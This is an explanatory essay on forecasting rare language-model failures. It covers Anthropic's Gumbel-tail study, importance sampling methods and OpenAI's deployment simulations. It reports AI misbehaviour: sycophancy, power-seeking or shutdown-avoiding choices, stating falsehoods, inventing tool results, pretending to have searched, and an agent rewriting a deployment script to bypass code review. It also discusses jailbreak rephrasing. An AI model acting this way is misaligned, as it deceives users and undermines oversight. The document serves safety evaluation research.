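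However, the A/B results were consistent with the testers' concerns. The Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to validate people, and a model with that fault would be expected to please users in an A/B test. Suppose a genuinely better model and a more flattering one would each win such a test 80% of the time. A win would then leave the odds of sycophancy unchanged. OpenAI treated the result as a reason to discount the testers' warning, although it had almost no bearing on whether the warning was right.

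OpenAI's error of judgement was therefore largely a misunderstanding of what the A/B test measured. OpenAI could have resolved the disagreement before launch by having people or a model grade a few thousand of the test's replies for sycophancy. The company still faces pressure to rely on users' approval. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some paying users said they preferred the old model, and OpenAI restored it for them until February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

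## Forecasting rare failures from small test sets: Anthropic's 2025 study

Grading a few thousand replies will usually reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred replies, but almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million. Such rare failures add up in a popular chatbot. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean about 2,500 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a test set in which none occurs.

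### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes n independently drawn test prompts, with one run each. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives it by taking logarithms:

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

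For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The statistician Hanley publicised this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

After 1,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million single-prompt conversations. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean prompts. (The same arithmetic limits how rare a failure a simulated deployment can detect.)

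Running the same prompts more often doesn't lower this bound for new prompts, as in the earlier example of 200 items without a failure. In the worst case, each item either always fails or never fails. The chance of n clean items is then (1 − Q)ⁿ for any number of runs, where Q is the item-population rate. The bound therefore stays at 3/n whether the 1,000 items produced 1,000 clean responses or 100,000.

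Rerunning items that all passed once reveals differences between them, as Broadwater and Broadwater found with AIR-Bench. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always picked the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues use small failure probabilities like these, which a pass-or-fail count discards.

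### Three measures of deployment risk

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled output shows a chosen behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. It is the failure probability f(x) with that behaviour as the failure. For a deployment with n queries x₁, …, xₙ, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ).
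- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which f(x) exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response: 1 − [1 − f(x₁)] × … × [1 − f(xₙ)].

These measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of failing, the worst-query risk is also 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The developer should expect about one failure, even though no single query would look dangerous in testing.

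Aggregate risk is the measure closest to an ordinary failure rate. Before n independent queries are drawn, its expected value is 1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ, so for a given n it depends only on the average failure probability, Q. Worst-query risk depends on the upper extreme of the distribution of failure probabilities, and it matters most when an attacker can find the most effective prompt and reuse it.

### The Gumbel-tail method

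To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues estimate T(n), the failure probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They first convert each test query's failure probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log f).

The score rises with f and spreads out very small probabilities. It is −2.63 for f = 0.000001, −2.22 for f = 0.0001 and 0.37 for f = 0.5.

They then take the ten highest scores among the m test queries and estimate how rare each one is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a plot in the original paper that the i-th highest score counts as one that a share i/(m + 1) of queries reaches. With 1,000 test queries, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Least squares fits a line to the ten points:

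log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in n reaches, set the share to 1/n:

−log n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the result as −(log n − b)/a, but the sign of b is wrong. It should be −(log n + b)/a, which agrees with the previous line of their derivation and with Schwarzer and Niekum. The last step converts the score ψ back into a probability, T(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

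Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws approaches one of three types. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Language model scores are not guaranteed to belong to this type. Jones and colleagues argue that they do, by analogy with pretraining scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises.

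A straight line in these scores means that −log T(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that the top 1-in-100 query has f = 0.000001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has f = 0.0001. Then −log f falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the line through these two points continues as follows:

| One query in | −log f | f | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
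| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

In this example, a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the sign of b as printed, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

An ordinary test with one run per query would almost certainly find no failures, and the developer would learn only that the average rate was probably below 0.3%. Under the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably also include one that fails about once in 60 attempts. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1-in-100 query had f = 0.00001 instead, the line would be flatter in n and the forecast for one query in 100,000 would drop sixfold, to 0.28%.

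### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals to write 100,000 queries for each substance or agent, then randomly split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

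In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one fixed sentence containing a correct piece of information. Its exact probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, which can be computed in one pass through the model without sampling. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so this probability understates how often the model conveys it.

The log-normal comparison method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all test queries, so its forecasts depend mainly on typical queries. Forecasts of worst-query risk were too high or too low by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) with the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) with the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for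 a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no interval that a developer could use to identify these forecasts. In its public summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

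Larger test sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal one:

| Test queries | Deployment queries | Error, Gumbel-tail | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

With 100 test queries, the line depends on the top tenth of the test set, which may not be the extreme tail. With 1,000 queries, it depends on the top hundredth.

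The advantage was larger for behaviour frequency. The researchers measured the probability of a key word, such as a necessary ingredient, given the query and the start of the sentence. They then forecast how many queries would raise this probability above thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, when such queries were so rare that the test set would not be expected to contain one. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

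A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual jailbreaks. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from using the highest probability in the test set. However, these probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases where no test query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly exceeded one half. Checking for the key word is a crude way to detect jailbreaks, since a response can contain it without giving usable instructions.

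### Power-seeking choices and red-teaming

The method can also forecast failures that no user is trying to cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. The researchers combined these with 107 two-option questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For each question, f was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option under a given system prompt, and the researchers forecast the highest f among the system prompts in a deployment.

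The average absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful for questions where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned option the more likely choice, and on those questions the errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. For summary measures over ten questions at a time, the log-normal method did slightly better (0.056 against 0.073). Jones and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use, and Gringras's comparison of answer formats supports this concern.

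The study's last application was red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model fail. A red-teamer with a fixed budget could generate many queries with the cheap Claude 3.5 Haiku or far fewer with the more expensive Sonnet. Forecasts from small samples of both identified the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the model that was more often better would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude in worst-query risk, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Anthropic reports only the 79% in its summary. That figure better reflects the consequences of choosing wrongly, which are small when the options are nearly equal, but a red-teamer won't know beforehand whether they are.

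### Where the straight line fails

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments ensured this by randomly splitting one pool of queries. Of the four gaps, the method addresses item sampling, in the extreme case where the items that matter are too rare to appear in the test, and assumes that the prompt-mix gap is zero. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that users may find new applications for a more capable model.

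The attackers in the study also did not adapt to the model's earlier answers, because every query came from the same instructions. A real attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, and rephrasing alone can change the risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. On a subset of 100 requests, the share that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts rose from 11% for the original wording to 61% for the worst rewrite. A forecast based on first attempts would not apply to the prompts such an attacker eventually sends.

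Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small test set can miss the prompts that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time. A test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a forecast that extends the line through those scores doesn't account for the jailbreak.

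Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by model size. These figures are deliberately unfavourable, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used.

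Forecasts can also be too high if scores level off near a maximum, because the line keeps rising. Schwarzer and Niekum saw signs of this when they forecast the length and toxicity of WildChat replies from 5,000 test prompts. They also show that the usual way of assigning ranks to the ten highest scores makes the line slightly too steep on average, which raises forecasts. This may be one reason the original forecasts were too low only 34% of the time rather than half the time.

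Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow a straight line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts also improved the forecasts, but the models then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept replies normal and cut the squared error about threefold. Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative, because a model may start its reply harmlessly and fail later. They therefore checked full replies in the password game and found no leaks in 8,064 samples from each trained model.

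### Importance sampling for a single prompt

The Gumbel-tail method needs f(x) for every test query, and measuring a very small f(x) by plain sampling takes many responses. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million responses to one prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by using fixed sentences, and suggested importance sampling as a better solution.

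Importance sampling draws responses from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to the prompt, q(y) the probability that the second model gives it, and h(y) equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

f(x) = average over responses from the second model of [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

The formula works because the second model produces each response q(y)/p(y) times as often as the original model would, and the weight p(y)/q(y) cancels this. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses, the second fails half the time, and every failure has a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 responses from the second model, about 250 will be failures, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate. With 500 responses from the original model, the chance of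 seeing no failures is 95%.

The weights vary across responses. The estimate is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every failure that the original can. But if the second model rarely produces a kind of failure that makes up much of the original model's risk, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Angell and colleagues made their second model by changing the original's internal activations to weaken refusals. To keep the importance weights stable, they mixed its token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original model after the first part of each response. On five open models, their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't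 use it on most commercial systems.

They also used these estimates to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries, with good results. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests into test and deployment sets, so practically every request had rewrites in both. The deployment set was also little more than twice the size of the test set. And because they used the observed distribution of f without extending its tail, their prediction could not exceed the highest value in the test set. The experiment supports the estimates of f(x), but is weak evidence about new requests or much larger deployments.

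Liu and colleagues' method needs no second model. It starts many responses at once, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted responses look likely to fail. The software can replace them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and reduce the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. It then continues all 100 with the original model and estimates the probability of failure by adding up the weights of those that fail. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

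For still rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the second model by adjusting the original's weights, without any examples of the failure. For a set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The team could check the true probability of these events, such as whether certain tokens appeared in the output, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The team also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which repeatedly edits a completion and accepts or rejects each change. That method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

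All of these methods hold the prompt fixed, so they can't reveal a dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and neither can extra runs. The same is true of *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a small number of attempts at each item to predict how many items will show a behaviour after up to thousands of attempts each.

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to the prompts themselves, generating dangerous ones more often than they would normally occur and giving them less weight. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu and Hilton that did this for randomly generated inputs. This method estimates a failure rate over a whole population of prompts, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates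 their rate as zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which researchers know for artificial inputs but not for the messages that users will send.

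## Predicting failure rates from past conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

The developer of a popular chatbot can draw user messages at random from its logs, even though nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular message. In deployment simulation, the developer takes conversations that users had with an old model, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. This forecasts the new model's failure rate, which the developer can check after release. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared them directly with failure rates in use.

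### The five steps

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how many replies a grader model flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
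5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the replies that users actually received, and compare.

The method combines the two designs. It reuses old prompts and collects new responses to them, as in a fixed design, but the prompts are a random sample of real traffic, as in a random design. The recipe is "draw from last winter's conversations", and Q is the new model's failure rate over all of those conversations.

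The item-sampling gap is then ordinary chance error. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 should contain about 20 cases, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about 2 per 100,000. The prompt-mix gap depends on how much the conversations change between the two periods. They will change a little even if users keep their habits, because the new model has to continue conversations that contain the old model's replies.

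### Three ways to forecast GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cover four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, simulated and real.

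The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The no-change baseline assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the last one. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, the fixed set behind OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories. To turn its scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

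log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β.

Each line has two coefficients and is fitted to only three data points (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), so its prediction for the next model can easily be far off. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies except in the second column.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Measured in use |
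|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
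| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The second and last columns show how far the failure rate on a fixed set can be from the scored rate in use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts but in only 0.063% of real replies, so the fixed-set rate was about 330 times as high. That ratio is about 60 for sexual content and more than 1,200 for graphic violence, so no single conversion factor can correct the scores. Dividing every score by 300 would give a rate five times too low for sexual content and four times too high for graphic violence.

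Failure rates on the fixed set also did not provide an upper bound on failure rates in deployment. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt on non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, yet both types of failure occurred in deployment, at rates of 11.4 and 4.6 per 100,000 respectively. A perfect score may mean only that the new model no longer makes the mistakes earlier models made.

### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

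A developer may first want to know which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where a failure's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. There were 13 such cases in the nine categories that had Challenging Prompts. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts were right in 7 (54%), about the number expected by chance. With the other categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

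Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the set predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. This difference is much smaller, and 10 cases are too few to establish it. But the extremism misses are still failures of the fixed set, because a benchmark that every model passes can't predict an increase in the failure rate.

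Small changes were harder to predict. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Predicting whether a failure rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, because any bias that affects the old and new models equally cancels out, as it does in a ranking. For example, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation predicted the direction correctly, but its rate for GPT-5.1 was much too low.

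### Whether the forecast rates beat assuming no change

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with the no-change baseline. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others with every model, so any forecast that gets these broad differences right will correlate highly with the actual rates. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

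The formal test found no advantage either. It scored each forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of failures in N real replies. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is the measured rate, K/N. The simulation scored better than the no-change baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, only that the study gives no evidence of an overall gain.

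Under this scoring rule, a twofold error costs about a hundred times as much for a failure with a rate of 300 per 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3. A few common kinds of dishonesty therefore largely decided the result:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its own reasoning indicates is not true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
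| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's large gain in the second row almost exactly offset its loss in the first. The third row, calculator hacking, accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation underpredicted its rate 21-fold, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. At the real rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three, so sampling chance can't explain the error.

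Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer learns which categories changed this much only after release. The split also favours the simulation in the first group, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold there.

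A developer could still reasonably prefer the simulation, because a check before release should detect a threefold rise in invented tool results, and the no-change forecast can never predict a rise. This evidence supports using the simulation to warn of such rises, but not to estimate typical rates more accurately. OpenAI's summary doesn't show this limitation, since it compares the methods only on the categories that changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also reports the 92% and the 54% but not the comparison with the no-change forecast.

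### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

A forecast is most convincing when its makers could not have adjusted it to fit the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been in use for about six weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day.

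After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. The p-values changed at each stage:

| Forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
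|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.199 | 0.0059 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.657 | 0.0469 |

The last figure comes from a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, the difference between their scores in each category would be equally likely to favour either method. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real results do, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.0469. Williams and colleagues write that this result "should not be described as confirmatory" because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

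The forecasts made before release, the only ones made under the conditions of a real release decision, did not significantly beat either baseline. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved software, because the team had not seen the outcomes. But the evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than a selected set of old failures does is modest. Three categories (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism) account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage, and in two of them GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the fixed set.

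### Errors from the software and errors from the prompts

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could also run the simulation on conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. This third rate divides the total error into two factors:

forecast / measured rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / measured rate),

where the first three rates are simulated and GPT-5.4 writes the replies throughout. The first factor compares old and new conversations within the same software, so it corresponds to the prompt-mix gap. The second compares simulated with real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it corresponds to the behaviour-change gap.

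Differences between the simulation software and the production environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the software must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. This is plausible because calculator hacking involves the browser, which may behave differently in a simulation than in the product. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users. They report that they have since fixed this, but give no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much it helped.

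It is encouraging that the prompts mattered less, because a developer can repair software but can't know next month's conversations. The differences between Challenging Prompts and real use were much larger, from 60-fold to 1,200-fold. Drawing prompts at random from recent traffic seems to remove most of the prompt-mix gap, at least between releases a few months apart.

The two factors can also cancel each other out, so the exact match for violent wrongdoing, 15.9 forecast and 15.9 measured, may be partly luck. Of the 11 forecasts for harmful content, 8 were too low and 2 were too high. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

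Using more recent conversations might reduce the errors further. Failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over seven weeks and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) applied the method, which it called "still experimental", to the next model. It forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, but OpenAI expected users to see a lower rate because the simulation left out the safeguards around the model. The card also warned of sometimes significant biases, which were visible when OpenAI re-simulated GPT-5.4.

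### Finding failures that are not on the list

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, addresses failures that OpenAI has no test for, as was the case with sycophancy in April 2025. The study gives only one example, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which OpenAI was not tracking before that release. When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release with conversations from GPT-5, their automated search found the behaviour.

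The old model had not behaved this way, so the conversations used in the simulation contained no examples of the failure. The new model still showed it when given ordinary prompts from those conversations. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the search, and it was very common, with the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. They call the result "limited positive evidence about sensitivity".

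For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The prediction assumed that the search would find anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such failures, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The search found nothing new, but this supports the prediction only if the search detects everything that appears ten times. Having found one common behaviour is little evidence that it does.

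### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying a coding agent's task also requires the files, programs and other systems that the agent used, sometimes hundreds of times. The files may have changed since then, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The tool simulator could use four kinds of information:

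- the original run, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a task in random order and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools in this test, so a different or more capable judge might still notice differences.

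A simulation that looks realistic can also give the wrong failure rate. To check the rates, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's guesses, though it covers only one model and one company's employees.

OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal tasks and counted serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, Astra rewrote the deployment script to add an exception to a rule that allowed only reviewed code into production. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and errors in the simulated tools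 should affect both models similarly.

The absolute rate of 0.063% is less certain. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes tell them apart, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested more often than Sol's did. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use inside the company rather than by the public.

### A public substitute for private logs

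Outsiders can't repeat the main study because only OpenAI has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, could replace OpenAI's conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful considering that the conversations were two or three years old, but too unreliable for a decision about a single category.

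In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one.

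The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as false claims to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. (They must have calculated this figure differently from their average error over all the misalignment categories, which was only 3.6-fold.) About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so there were few opportunities for failures of this kind.

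Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader is unlikely to detect from a confident answer alone.

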